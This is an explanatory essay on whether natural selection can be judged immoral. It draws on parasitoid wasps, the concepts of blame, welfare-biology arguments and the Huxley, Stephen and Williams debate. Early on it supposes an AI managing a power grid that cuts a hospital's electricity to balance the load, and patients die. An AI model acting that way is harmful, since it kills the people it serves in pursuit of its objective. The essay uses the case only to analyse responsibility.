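# Can natural selection be judged morally, and what follows for judging the harms of advanced AI?

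## What does it mean to judge a process, an act or an agent morally?

Moral assessment means judging things good or bad and acts right or wrong, and holding people to account for what they do. Its vocabulary developed to describe human conduct. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much of it applies to natural selection, the process that gave living things their adaptations, and to animals that live by killing other animals. The prospect of machines more capable than people raises the same question about them.

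Parasitoid wasps are a standard example. The review *Beyond sex allocation* explains that a parasitoid lives on a host, as a parasite does, but destroys it and has only one victim in its life. *Transforming hosts into nurseries and nutrients* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100,000 described species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives. In *Nonmoral Nature*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that in some species the mother paralyses a caterpillar with a toxin and lays an egg on its body. The larva hatches, pierces the caterpillar's skin and eats the fat bodies and digestive organs first. It leaves the heart and central nervous system until last, so the caterpillar stays alive and fresh for most of the meal.

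Suppose a machine runs a regional power grid and pursues an objective that takes no account of people. One winter it cuts the supply to a hospital to balance the load, and patients die, though the machine bore them no malice. The word "immoral" doesn't quite fit the larva or the machine, but perhaps for different reasons, since the larva has no idea what a caterpillar is, while the machine might have predicted the deaths to the hour.

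### A process without foresight

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because individuals with them leave more offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin on what it requires: individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Darwin gave the example of a wolf with unusually long legs, which catches more prey, avoids starvation and has long-legged cubs. Over many generations, long legs spread through the population.

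A textbook model makes the process exact. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A and a, with frequencies p and q, in a large population that mates at random. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ stand for the reproductive success of animals with two copies of A, one copy and none. The frequency of A in the next generation is then

p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

If the two versions start out equally common and the three success rates are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, A rises from 50 per cent to about 52 per cent in one generation. The terms on the right-hand side describe only animals that already exist and how well they reproduce. None of them represents a future goal or what the animals feel. A habit of eating the heart last will spread if it leaves the wasp with more offspring, whatever it does to the caterpillar. In *Good Design*, the biologist Richard Dawkins calls natural selection a blind watchmaker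 because it "does not see ahead".

Natural selection is nonetheless an optimiser, a process or system that searches among possibilities and keeps those that score well on some measure. Mutation supplies the possibilities and the measure is number of offspring, but nobody does the scoring. A chess program is also an optimiser, but it examines possible future positions and chooses moves for what they lead to. A superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would presumably look ahead in many more domains than chess. Calling all three optimisers is therefore little help in judging them morally, because optimisers can differ in foresight, which people usually care about when they assign blame.

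### Three verdicts and a fourth

"Immoral" can mean bad, wrong or blameworthy, which are different judgements. A state of affairs is bad if it is worse than its absence or than some alternative, and a process can be bad in the same sense because of its results. Something can be bad without anyone being at fault. An act is wrong if it broke a moral requirement that applied to whoever did it. An agent is blameworthy for an act if others may fairly hold that agent to account for it.

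Ordinary usage is much the same. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that people will call almost anything good or bad, including sounds, accidents and deaths, but keep "morally wrong" for things done on purpose. For example, breaking one's own leg is bad, but deliberately breaking someone else's is wrong. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a billion-word corpus of American English, only one arguably described unintentional behaviour. Blame is directed at a person and takes more information into account. People ask whether the person caused the harm and meant to. If the harm was intentional, they consider the person's reasons. If it was unintentional, they consider whether the person could and should have prevented it.

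Malle also reports studies that suggest otherwise, in which participants gave nearly the same ratings whether they were asked how wrong, how forbidden or how blameworthy an act was. But those studies asked about acts already done and used a rating scale for every question, which may have blurred the differences. Also, when an adult does something nasty on purpose, people will judge it wrong, forbidden and blameworthy, so a questionnaire about such cases is unlikely to show how the three judgments differ.

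Saying that something is "to blame" can mean only that it caused the damage, as when a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour or a cat for a broken vase, examples given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014). Nobody disputes that natural selection is to blame for the wasp's feeding habits in this causal sense. Judging someone blameworthy also differs from blaming them. A criminal may recognise that a partner's crime was wicked yet admire the partner for it.

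The fourth verdict concerns character. "Cruel" and "callous" describe what someone is like, while "wrong" describes something they did. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they judged neither request wrong. The philosopher Gary Watson describes this kind of blame as judging that a person has fallen short of some standard of excellence and that the conduct expresses what the person stands for. One can make this judgment without anger.

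Harmful behaviour alone is not enough to justify a character word such as "cruel". Gould compares the way a wasp larva eats a live caterpillar with the old English punishment for treason, in which the executioner drew out and burned the victim's entrails while keeping the victim alive. The order of destruction is similar, but the executioner intended to prolong the torment, whereas the larva's feeding habit spread because a dead caterpillar rots. Gould presents the comparison as part of an inappropriate, human-centred interpretation, and observes that people seem unable to describe these wasps without metaphors of battle and conquest.

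### One death, four causes

A single death can show how much moral judgments of a process, an act and an agent differ. A woman walking along a mountain road at night dies of a blow to the head. In the first version, a rock loosened by frost falls on her. In the second, a sleepwalking man drives his car into her. In the third, a driver runs her down because a gunman in the back seat will otherwise shoot the driver's daughter. In the fourth, a driver runs her down for the insurance money.

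| Cause of death | Bad? | Wrong? | Blameworthy? | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rock | Yes | No | No | None to judge |
| Sleepwalker | Yes | Disputed | No, barring earlier negligence | No evidence |
| Driver under duress | Yes | Yes, on most views | Much less, or not at all | Little evidence |
| Murderer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Callous |

The first column never changes, because she loses the same years of life each time. The rest depends on what stood behind the blow.

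People disagree about whether the sleepwalker did anything wrong. Some say that a requirement applies only to someone able to follow it, so none applied to him while he slept, and he did no more wrong than the rock did. Others say that killing an innocent person is wrong however it happens, but that being asleep excuses him. Both sides agree that he is not to blame for what he did asleep. If he had driven in his sleep before and still left the keys in the car, both would blame him for what he did, or failed to do, while awake.

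The driver under duress shows the difference between an excuse and a justification. In an example of Malle's, a father who hurts his daughter while pulling sea-urchin spines from her foot has a justification, because his reason means the act was not wrong. With an excuse, the act is still wrong. The philosopher Erin Kelly argues in *What Is an Excuse?* that excusing conditions bring in considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is an appropriate response to wrongdoing. Most people would say that the driver had no right to trade a stranger's life for a daughter's, and that it would be unfair to condemn a parent harshly for doing it. If the gunman had threatened a bus full of children, some would say that the driver acted rightly, and so had a justification rather than an excuse.

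An act can also be wrong without any bad result. Suppose that the murderer swerves too late and misses, and the woman walks on without noticing. Nobody is worse off, but the attempt was still wrong and the driver is to blame for it. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in experiments also judge a failed attempt to harm to be just as wrong as a successful one, because judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what the person intended and believed.

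The same review reports that people tend to call an accidental harm "not wrong" and yet assign some blame and punishment for it, and more when the damage is severe. This is odd if blame is a response to wrongdoing, as most philosophers assume. Part of the explanation is that a bad outcome leads observers to suppose that someone was careless. Malle thinks the evidence for a direct effect of outcomes is weak, while Kupfer and colleagues think there is still a direct effect, especially on punishment. Either way, the finding describes how people judge and does not show that they judge fairly. It is also a reason for caution about very large harms, because someone who thinks about millions of animals being eaten alive, or a machine killing the people of a city, may feel that there must be a culprit before establishing that there is anyone to blame.

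### Agents, patients and two kinds of evil

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong, such as a waking adult. Philosophers dispute whether a moral agent must also be open to blame. A four-year-old who bites a playmate has perhaps done something wrong, though few would fully blame the child. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Whether a caterpillar is a moral patient depends, on most views, on whether it feels anything. If it doesn't, even the claim that the wasp's meal is bad is in doubt.

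*Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, uses "agent" for any system that starts a change in its surroundings, including floods and software viruses as well as people. Calling something an agent in this broad sense implies nothing about right and wrong.

An older pair of terms sorts harms by their origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) defines natural evils as bad states of affairs that do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, such as hurricanes and toothaches. Moral evils, such as murder and lying, do result from them. The terms come from theology, where "evil" means anything bad, without the modern suggestion of monstrous wickedness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil*, a coachman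 who has just learned that he is dying of cancer beats his horse without mercy. The cancer is a natural evil. The horse's pain is a moral evil because it results from the man's choice, but the same pain caused by colic would be a natural evil. The entry adds that if free choices themselves have natural causes, as many philosophers believe, the beating may have a natural origin as well as a moral one.

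The boundary between natural and moral evil also shifts over time. Floridi and Sanders point out that as people gain power over nature, they become responsible for harms their ancestors could not prevent. They argue that a death from smallpox, once a natural evil, would be a moral evil if it happened in the future, because people now have the means to prevent it. They also think computing has produced harms that fit neither category, and propose a third, "artificial evil", for harm caused by artificial agents. If such an agent acts with real independence from its makers, they hold, there may be no one to blame. The deaths at the hospital might be artificial evil, or they might be moral evil by whoever connected the machine to the grid. The answer depends partly on what an artificial system would need to be a moral agent itself.

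### Amoral and immoral

To call something immoral is to condemn it by moral standards, as we condemn a murderer. To call it amoral is to say that those standards do not apply to it, as they do not apply to a falling rock. But people also use "amoral" for someone who understands morality and does not care about it. Such a person can still be condemned, usually in part for that indifference. "Indifferent" is ambiguous in the same way, because both a falling rock and a contract killer can be called indifferent to the people they kill. Anyone who describes a superintelligence as indifferent to human beings still has to say which of the two it resembles.

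Calling something amoral means that it cannot act wrongly or be blamed, but it may still be bad. The prize-winning Oxford essay *Consistent Vegetarianism and the Suffering of Wild Animals* argues that one can believe a lion causes real harm, and that people should prevent it, while accepting that the lion is not a moral agent. The essay suggests that such arguments may seem counter-intuitive partly because guilt and wrongness so often go together in human affairs. Someone can therefore deny that natural selection is immoral without saying anything in its favour.

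Whether we call something bad or blameworthy affects how we should respond to it. Resentment makes sense towards a being that could have shown regard for others and did not. The philosopher P. F. Strawson treated such feelings as the core of regarding someone as responsible. A rock cannot show regard for anyone, so it makes no sense to resent it, and breaking up a dangerous boulder is not punishment. But badness alone is enough to justify prevention. We can put a net across the slope or lock away a sleepwalker's keys without first deciding whether anyone is guilty.

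When we excuse someone, we concede that they did wrong. A rock cannot do wrong, so it needs no excuse. If the machine on the power grid is amoral in the way a rock is, it needs none either, and pleading that it "did not know any better" is as misplaced as accusing it. But the people who built it and gave it control of the grid are moral agents, and the machine's being amoral does not excuse them.

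## Does natural selection produce more suffering than well-being?

Whether the results of natural selection are bad on balance depends partly on facts. Biologists can count how many animals hatch and how many die young, but it is much harder to find out what the animals feel. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science to study this question and defined an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering. Ng concluded that most animals that can feel probably have negative welfare. Many later writers have agreed, often citing Ng, although part of Ng's argument contained a mathematical mistake that Ng later helped to correct.

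### The argument from reproduction

In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to replace them, so if a pair has N offspring over a lifetime, N − 2 die early. N is often large. Ng gives figures of four to six eggs for a starling's clutch, 6,000 to 20,000 for a bullfrog's brood, and two million for one spawning of a common scallop.

If N = 1,000, for example, two offspring survive and 998 die. If each early death involves d units of suffering, the deaths add up to 998d, and each survivor's life must contain 499d units of net well-being to balance them. A frog's life seems unlikely to contain that much. But many of the young die as eggs, or as larvae with very simple nervous systems. If only 1 per cent of those that die are sentient by then, only about ten deaths involve suffering, and each survivor's life needs to contain only about 5d.

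In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes*, Horta (2010) argues that suffering prevails in nature mainly because of r-selection, the strategy of producing many young and investing little in each. This is the general strategy among invertebrates and is common among fish and amphibians. Horta argues that most sentient animals therefore starve or are killed by predators soon after they begin to feel, with little time for anything pleasant. People overlook this because they picture adult elephants and gazelles. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) concludes that suffering "plausibly dominates" happiness, and adds that even the adults of small species often live only weeks or months, so they have little happiness to offset a painful death.

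Tomasik argues that wild animals' efforts to stay alive do not show that they find life worth living. Most of them probably do not understand death, he says, and a will to live would spread whether or not life was pleasant, because animals without it would leave few offspring. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that their lives contain more suffering than well-being.

A calculation about Atlantic cod shows how much the balance of suffering and well-being depends on the inputs. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, report Horta's example of a cod that can lay two million eggs, of which 10 per cent hatch. Horta gives each hatchling a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and ten seconds of suffering before it dies, so the expected suffering is 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Browning and Veit then add the two survivors, which live for 16 years each.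 They score the hatchlings' suffering at the maximum of 100 and the adults' lives at a barely positive 0.1, and find that the pleasure outweighs the suffering more than eight times over, though those inputs give a ratio of about five. If each hatchling suffers for a minute instead of ten seconds, the suffering outweighs the pleasure. Horta has since revised the original estimates, describing them as excessively moderate.

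The scores of 100 and 0.1 also assume that a minute of the worst suffering counts a thousand times as much as a minute of an adult cod's mild contentment. Some pessimists would set the ratio higher. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* (2025), argues that nobody would accept ten minutes of torture in return for an extra week of life. A week contains about a thousand ten-minute periods, so anyone who refuses the trade counts a minute of torture as more than a thousand times as important as a minute of extra life. Nobody has measured the ratio for a cod, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

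### What pain and pleasure cost

Ng's second argument starts from the fact that feelings use up resources. The human brain makes up 2 or 3 per cent of body weight but consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy. A capacity for pain or pleasure will therefore spread only if the behaviour it produces makes up for the resources it uses. On Ng's account, the gap between how success feels and how failure feels is what changes behaviour. Pleasure alone could supply that gap if starving animals felt slightly pleased and well-fed ones ecstatic. But Ng assumes that each extra unit of pleasure takes more resources than the one before, so it takes fewer resources to get part of the gap from pleasure and part from pain.

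Now suppose that n animals fail for every one that succeeds. Let E be the enjoyment of one success, which costs x, and S the suffering of one failure, which costs y. For a fixed total cost of x + ny, the gap E + S is largest when

nE′(x) = S′(y)

where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. An extra unit of resources for the pain of failure costs the species n units, one for each animal that fails, so it is worth having only if it produces n times as much feeling. With diminishing returns, that happens only when y is small. The model therefore predicts that the more common failure is, the less each failure hurts in comparison with the pleasure of each success. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

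Ng thought that failures would be numerous enough for total suffering, nS, to exceed total enjoyment, E, even though the suffering in each was mild. Ng called this result the Buddhist Premise and supported it with a diagram. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, Groff and Ng (2019) showed that this result does not follow, because the balance depends on how fast the returns diminish. The table gives the balance under three possible rules, assuming 100 failures for every success and the same rule for pain and pleasure.

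| Feeling produced by C units of resources | Enjoyment of one success, compared with suffering of one failure | Overall balance |
|---|---|---|
| Cube root of C | 10 times as great | Suffering is 10 times enjoyment |
| Square root of C | 100 times as great | Equal |
| C to the power ¾ | 1,000,000 times as great | Enjoyment is 10,000 times suffering |

All three rules have diminishing returns, the only condition Ng had required. Groff and Ng proved that suffering is certain to predominate if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, but they found no evidence about whether it does. They also tried a logarithmic rule, by analogy with perception. People can see that an 11-centimetre line is longer than a 10-centimetre one, but cannot tell 101 centimetres from 100. Under this rule, suffering predominates in animals with a large budget for feeling, and enjoyment predominates in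 those with a small one. If the budget corresponds to the intensity of experience, animals with more vivid feelings may have a worse balance of enjoyment to suffering. Groff and Ng offer this only as an illustration. *How much do wild animals suffer* (Groff, 2019), a plain-language summary, also stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates.

Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, doubts even the prediction that pain is milder where early death is common. A baby sea turtle will probably die within days, but one that survives will need its flippers for another 50 to 80 years, and it learns from pain to protect them. Natural selection shapes the nervous system through the turtles that survive, and those that die hatch with the same kind of nervous system. Mild pain is more plausible in adult mayflies, which live for a day or two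 and have little need of an intact leg after mating. Hunger also counts against the prediction, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. Chronic pain can also persist because it does not stop an animal from breeding, whereas an animal in constant bliss would probably neglect to eat.

These objections weaken the model but don't show that suffering predominates. Gloor recommends either staying uncertain or studying the lives of individual animals, and quotes Groff as giving this kind of argument "relatively low epistemic weight". *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* takes the second approach and points out that dying fish behave as if they were in intense pain. One reader objected that people are a poor guide to such animals. Humans have few children and a lot to lose from an injury, but for an animal with thousands of young, a single mating may be worth a high risk of losing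 a limb. Pleasure might then be much stronger relative to pain than it is in people. This is also a guess about evolution, and such reasoning can easily be made to support either side.

### Brief deaths and ordinary days

Mortality figures record that an animal died and perhaps how, but not what the death felt like. Browning and Veit argue that many deaths are less terrible than they look. Most predators kill quickly, because prey that is still struggling may escape. Injured animals may also feel little at first. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy" and noticed his injuries only afterwards. In experiments, rats that had been exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reversed the effect.

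Other deaths are slow. Tomasik cites a description of a lioness taking five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. If caterpillars can feel, those eaten alive by wasp larvae may suffer for weeks. Tomasik also points out that once an animal is certain to die, natural selection no longer limits how bad its death can feel. Browning and Veit answer that a numbing response that helps some animals escape may also spare those that don't. That is plausible for an antelope in a chase, but less so for a starving fish larva.

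Browning and Veit's case is stronger for animals that live long enough to have ordinary days. Hunger is unpleasant, but eating is pleasant, and exploring, resting in a warm den and being with companions may be too. Young animals play, and the presence of natural opioids suggests that birds enjoy singing. They suspect that being alive may itself feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys living has more reason to keep itself alive. *Suffering and Meaning in the Lives of Wild Animals* (Gardner, 2022) argues that animals' lives can also contain meaning, which may offset suffering even if pleasure does not.

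Pessimists answer that fear spoils many of these days. Tomasik cites experiments in which mice exposed to a cat still had learning problems two to four weeks later. But the mice could not escape, an objection Browning and Veit raise to experiments of this kind, and a wild mouse usually can. Wild prey feed less and avoid some places when predators are about, but such caution need not involve constant dread. Constant stress also damages health, so natural selection should tend to limit it. Animal welfare science has concentrated on negative experiences, according to a review quoted by Rethink Priorities, so there is little research on animals' pleasures. The pleasures that Browning and Veit list are therefore mostly conjecture, as they admit, and so is the claim that such pleasures are rare.

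### Which animals feel anything?

The smallest animals are the most numerous. Tomasik cites an estimate that 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any one time, so even a small chance that they suffer makes the expected amount of suffering (the probability multiplied by the quantity) very large. *Most Animals Have Bad Lives* gives one writer's rough judgement that the chance of feeling pain is about 80 per cent for fish and about 60 per cent for insects and other arthropods.

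Uncertainty about whether a species is sentient at all affects how much it contributes to the total for nature as a whole, but does not make its own balance better or worse. If mayflies feel nothing, neither the deaths of their young nor the matings of the adults count. Uncertainty about when sentience begins, by contrast, reduces the expected suffering of the young without changing the estimate for the adults. This is why the break-even figure in the example above fell from 499d to about 5d.

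The evidence on when sentience begins is thin. The European Food Safety Authority, whose 2005 review Tomasik quotes, found that most fish and amphibian larvae are poorly developed at hatching but develop rapidly afterwards. Species that are well developed at hatching may be capable of awareness some time before they hatch. Browning and Veit suggest that very young larvae might feel only dimly, since a complex brain uses a lot of energy and does little to help an animal whose survival is mostly luck. Horta (2015) accepts in *The Problem of Evil in Nature* that many of the young may feel faintly or not at all, but argues that even mild suffering adds up when the numbers are huge. Mild pleasure adds up too, so his argument works only if the young experience more suffering than pleasure.

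### Bad compared with what?

Someone who calls nature bad on balance may be comparing it with a world without wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) defines a net-negative life as one that an individual would rather not have lived, because its bad experiences outweighed its good ones. If most wild animals live such lives, and only experiences count, a world without them would have been better. Most of the dispute is about this comparison, and the evidence on it supports neither side. The death rates of young animals are a good reason to take pessimism seriously, especially about species whose young can feel when they hatch and then starve slowly. But concluding that nature is bad on balance also requires figures for how intense the animals' pain is and how good or bad an ordinary day is for them, and nobody has those figures.

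The answer also depends on how one adds up the welfare of different animals. Horta points out that someone who cares about distribution may judge nature bad even if its total welfare is positive, because the happiness of the surviving cod does nothing for the hatchlings that starved. Some theories hold that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. On those theories, nature is worse than an empty planet if any animal suffers, and measuring welfare more accurately would not change that judgment.

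We can also compare the actual biosphere with a gentler one that still has animals but in which fewer of them die young. In a hypothetical example from Ng, an animal that survives to breed has a life worth 2 units and one that dies young has a life worth −1. If each parent has ten offspring and three survive, the total is 3 × 2 − 7 = −1. If each parent has five and two survive, the total is 2 × 2 − 3 = +1. The second population grows more slowly, so natural selection may favour the first. Ng also shows that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates need not reduce the number of animals once populations have stabilised. The general point is well supported, because natural selection favours whatever brood size leaves the most descendants, and that is very unlikely to be the brood size that gives animals the best lives.

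Ng thought that trying to make nature gentler by lowering birth rates across the natural world would be far too dangerous with existing knowledge, and advised against trying it soon. A more practical comparison is between wild animals' lives as they are and the lives the same animals would have with some help, such as treatment for a painful disease. Browning and Veit, who think that many wild animals have good lives, agree with Horta that there would be reason to reduce their suffering where this could be done without making things worse. That reason does not depend on whether the average cod would have been better off unborn.

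## Is natural selection immoral or only indifferent?

Someone who thinks that natural selection has made the world worse may still hesitate to call it immoral. Several Victorian writers shared this hesitation, and some of them condemned nature and excused it on the same page. In *Nature*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that nature kills every living thing once, often after tortures that only the worst human beings inflict on purpose. It burns people, crushes them with stones, starves them and freezes them, all with what Mill called "perfect and absolute recklessness". But he also thought it silly to expect ordinary human morality from nature. The poet Alexander Pope had asked whether gravitation should cease when someone goes by, and Mill accepted this as a fair reply to anyone who complains about a falling rock, though he added that a man who fired a cannon as someone went by and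 offered the same excuse would be guilty of murder.

Mill wanted to show that nature is a bad model for human conduct, so he did not need to decide whether nature was guilty of anything. He also listed hurricanes, cholera and swarms of locusts together, as if they all did harm in the same way.

In an 1856 letter in the archive of the Darwin Correspondence Project, Charles Darwin remarked that a chaplain to the Devil could fill a book with nature's "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel" works. In *To Asa Gray*, a letter of May 1860, he told the American botanist that there seemed to be too much misery in the world, and that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps to feed inside living caterpillars. In another letter *To Asa Gray*, written that July, Darwin compared a good man killed by lightning under a tree with a gnat snapped up by a swallow.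 He thought that the man and the gnat were "in same predicament", because God had planned neither death. The two cases differ in that a swallow's beak and wings suit it to catching gnats, while nothing about lightning suits it to killing people. This difference did not matter to Darwin, who was asking only about God's plans, but it later became central to the dispute.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender. In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, he argued that society makes ethical progress by combating the "cosmic process", which included the struggle for existence. He said the cosmos might well seem to stand condemned before the tribunal of ethics. Huxley wrote that the conscience of ancient thinkers revolted against "the moral indifference of nature" and should have found the cosmos guilty, "but few, or none, ventured to record that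 verdict". Job submitted in silence, while Greek and Indian philosophers defended the cosmos.

It is hard to see how something without a mind could be guilty of indifference. Earlier in the lecture, Huxley described how civilised justice came to distinguish "a merely wrong action" from a guilty one by its motive, and he did not suggest that the cosmos has motives. Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, argues that Huxley never held one fixed position on these questions. In an 1887 essay that Goslee quotes, Huxley imagined jumping on an anthill during a walk in the Alps. For the ants, this would be worse than the Lisbon earthquake, but it would not interrupt the order of nature. Huxley wrote that "disorder" is only a name for the part of that order which gives us pain.

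The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*. He rejected the argument that evolution is immoral because it is a kind of war and war is immoral, since he thought it wrong to treat animals as if they were people. A ferocious man knows what pain he is causing, but Stephen supposed that a wolf has no more idea of a sheep's feelings than a man has of an oyster's. The wolf is without mercy but "also without malice", and calling it cruel makes no more sense than calling the sheep cruel for eating grass. Stephen felt unable to say, however, whether nature as a whole is cruel because it adds to the sum of suffering.

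### Williams's charge

The argument that Stephen rejected came back almost a century later. In 1988 *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, printed *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, a paper by the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, with comments from four critics and a reply. Some philosophers had complained that Huxley went too far and should have called nature morally neutral, but Williams (1988) thought he had not gone far enough. Williams observed that condemnation and guilt are odd verdicts on something merely indifferent, and he proposed to charge nature with "gross immorality" rather than mere indifference.

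Williams thought "indifference" fairly described the physical universe. But he argued that natural selection is a process for maximising short-sighted selfishness, and that it regularly produces results people find repugnant. He called it immoral in the sense in which pacifists call war immoral. Pacifists condemn war for what it systematically does, even though they know that wars have complicated causes and seldom start because someone made a consciously evil decision. In this sense, Williams said, "immoral" need not imply "any intentional evil or personal accountability".

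"Selfishness" also has a special sense here, which comes from the theory of kin selection. The biologist William Hamilton had shown in 1964 that an animal can get its genes into the next generation by helping its relatives as well as by breeding. Let r be the probability that a relative shares a given gene with the helper through common descent. It is 0.5 for a parent or child and 0.25 for a nephew or niece. Natural selection favours helping when

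rB > C

where B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper, both in terms of future reproduction.

Williams gave the example of a daughter whose father will certainly die unless she helps. Her help is certain to save him, but she may die in the attempt. Suppose each would have four more offspring on average if they survived. Saving him is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, where 0.5 is their relatedness, while a probability p of dying reduces her own expected offspring by 4p. Natural selection favours the rescue if p is below 0.5. If she were saving a nephew with the same prospects, the limit would be 0.25. By the same rule, natural selection favours an animal giving food to its nephew rather than its daughter only if the nephew would gain more than twice as much from it. The rule predicts which inherited tendencies will spread, although no animal does this arithmetic.

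With this theory Williams could explain behaviour that earlier naturalists had admired. A ground squirrel that calls when it sees a predator may draw attention to itself, while a silent neighbour gets the warning without that risk. Calling should therefore not spread merely because it is good for the colony. Field studies found that the animals most likely to call are those with close relatives nearby. Williams also traced apparent generosity to the expectation of something in return and to manipulation, as when an anglerfish's lure draws a smaller fish towards its jaws. He denied that competition between groups would be any better, since successful groups replace others by driving them to extinction. In human terms, preferring this to competition between individuals would mean preferring systematic genocide to random murder.

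It is difficult to move from this theory to a moral charge, because a squirrel that risks its life to warn its nieces counts as selfish under Hamilton's rule, and so does a mother that starves to feed her young. The theologian John Cobb, one of the four critics, remarked in *Befriending an Amoral Nature* (1988) that people used to cite mother love as evidence that animals are not wholly selfish, and that for Williams it becomes the clearest evidence that they are. But this kind of selfishness benefits the nieces and the young. If "maximising selfishness" means only that genes spread when they cause more copies of themselves to exist, it is not yet a criticism. The case against natural selection has to rest on the harm that such genes do.

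### Killing within a species

Williams had plenty of evidence of harm. In one colony of ground squirrels, members of the same species killed about 8 per cent of the young. Males raided nests to eat a single pup, while females killed their competitors' whole litters and left the bodies. In a colony of prairie dogs, infanticide affected nearly half the litters, and the killers were sometimes close relatives of the victims. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first counts pups and the second counts litters. If half the litters in a colony each lose one pup out of five, only 10 per cent of the pups have died.

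Other cases involved siblings and rival males. One observer recorded a black eagle chick attacking its smaller sibling hundreds of times over three days, until the smaller chick died of wounds and starvation. In large mammals with horns or antlers, fights over females may kill or disable 5 to 10 per cent of adult males each breeding season.

The langur monkeys that the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied in India are the best example for Williams's purposes, because they show that natural selection can favour an act that does much more harm than good. These langurs often live in groups of related females with a single dominant male. Sooner or later a rival drives him out. A female that is still nursing usually does not ovulate, so the new male cannot yet father young with her, and he tries to kill her infant. The mother resists, and so may the infant's grandmother, aunts and older half-sisters,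 each of which has half as much at stake genetically as she does. The male may fail several times, but if he succeeds, the mother soon comes into heat and mates with him.

A male that kills an infant after a takeover gains only some time, whereas the mother loses an infant that needed just a little more milk before it could feed itself. Females would waste less effort in a population where males did not do this. But the trait spreads if it gives males even slightly more offspring than males without it, and no opposing tendency can spread among females as a group. A mother whose son kills infants will have more grandchildren than one whose son does not. Williams wrote that such conflicts are settled "strictly on a might-makes-right basis", not by justice or by net harm or benefit.

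This is an advance on the Victorian debate. Stephen had written that there is no struggle between a mother and her young, only the closest possible alliance. Williams could cite the biologist Robert Trivers, who showed in 1974 why we should expect a struggle. A kitten shares only half its genes with its mother and with each full sibling, so natural selection favours kittens that try to go on nursing after the mother would do better to save her milk for other offspring. Noisy quarrels over weaning are common in mammals.

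Williams also compared animals with the people of Houston, then apparently the most murderous large city in the United States. At its annual rate of 0.0003 murders per resident, someone would have to watch ten residents continuously for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one. Yet biologists who watch a wild population for a thousand hours or more tend to record a death from fighting. The comparison omits how many animals they watch. If they watched 100 animals for a thousand hours, that would be about 11 years of animal life, and one death would make the rate nearly 300 times Houston's. With 1,000 animals, it would be about 30 times Houston's. Biologists may also choose to watch when fights are most common, such as in the breeding season, which would inflate the rate.

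The figures for squirrels and prairie dogs each describe a single colony, and all of this evidence dates from before 1988. It shows that killing within a species can be common and can benefit the killer, but it does not give a reliable rate for any of these species or for animals in general. Williams did not think his argument depended on such cases, because he thought "the inescapable arithmetic of predation and parasitism" was enough to make nature morally unacceptable. That arithmetic does not settle whether suffering outweighs well-being, but he did not need to show that it does, because one can condemn a practice for the harm it does without showing that it does more harm than good.

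### Does the comparison with war hold?

Cobb accepted most of the biology but objected to the moral argument. He distinguished two ways of doing ethics. The first is to form an ideal and condemn whatever falls short of it, even if nothing else was possible. Cobb remarked that people have long used this method to conclude that infants are terribly sinful. The second, which he preferred, is to ask whether someone with real options chose the better one. A langur may not have such options, and natural selection certainly does not.

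On this view the comparison with war fails. Some pacifists morally criticize only people who could have avoided war. Even those who condemn war as such usually believe there are better ways to deal with human conflicts, and can say what they are. According to Cobb, Williams implied that evolution should not have occurred, or should have gone differently, but gave no hint of the alternative. Neither Cobb nor Williams believed in an all-powerful being, but Cobb allowed that outrage would be justified if one had set up the process, because such a being could have produced a rich living world without the waste and suffering.

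If nobody could have done otherwise, nobody did wrong, so Cobb's objection defeats any claim that natural selection acts wrongly. It is much weaker against the claim that natural selection's results are bad. When plague killed a third of a medieval town, no one there knew how to stop it, but it was still a catastrophe. To call it bad, we only have to compare the town with how it would have been without the plague, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

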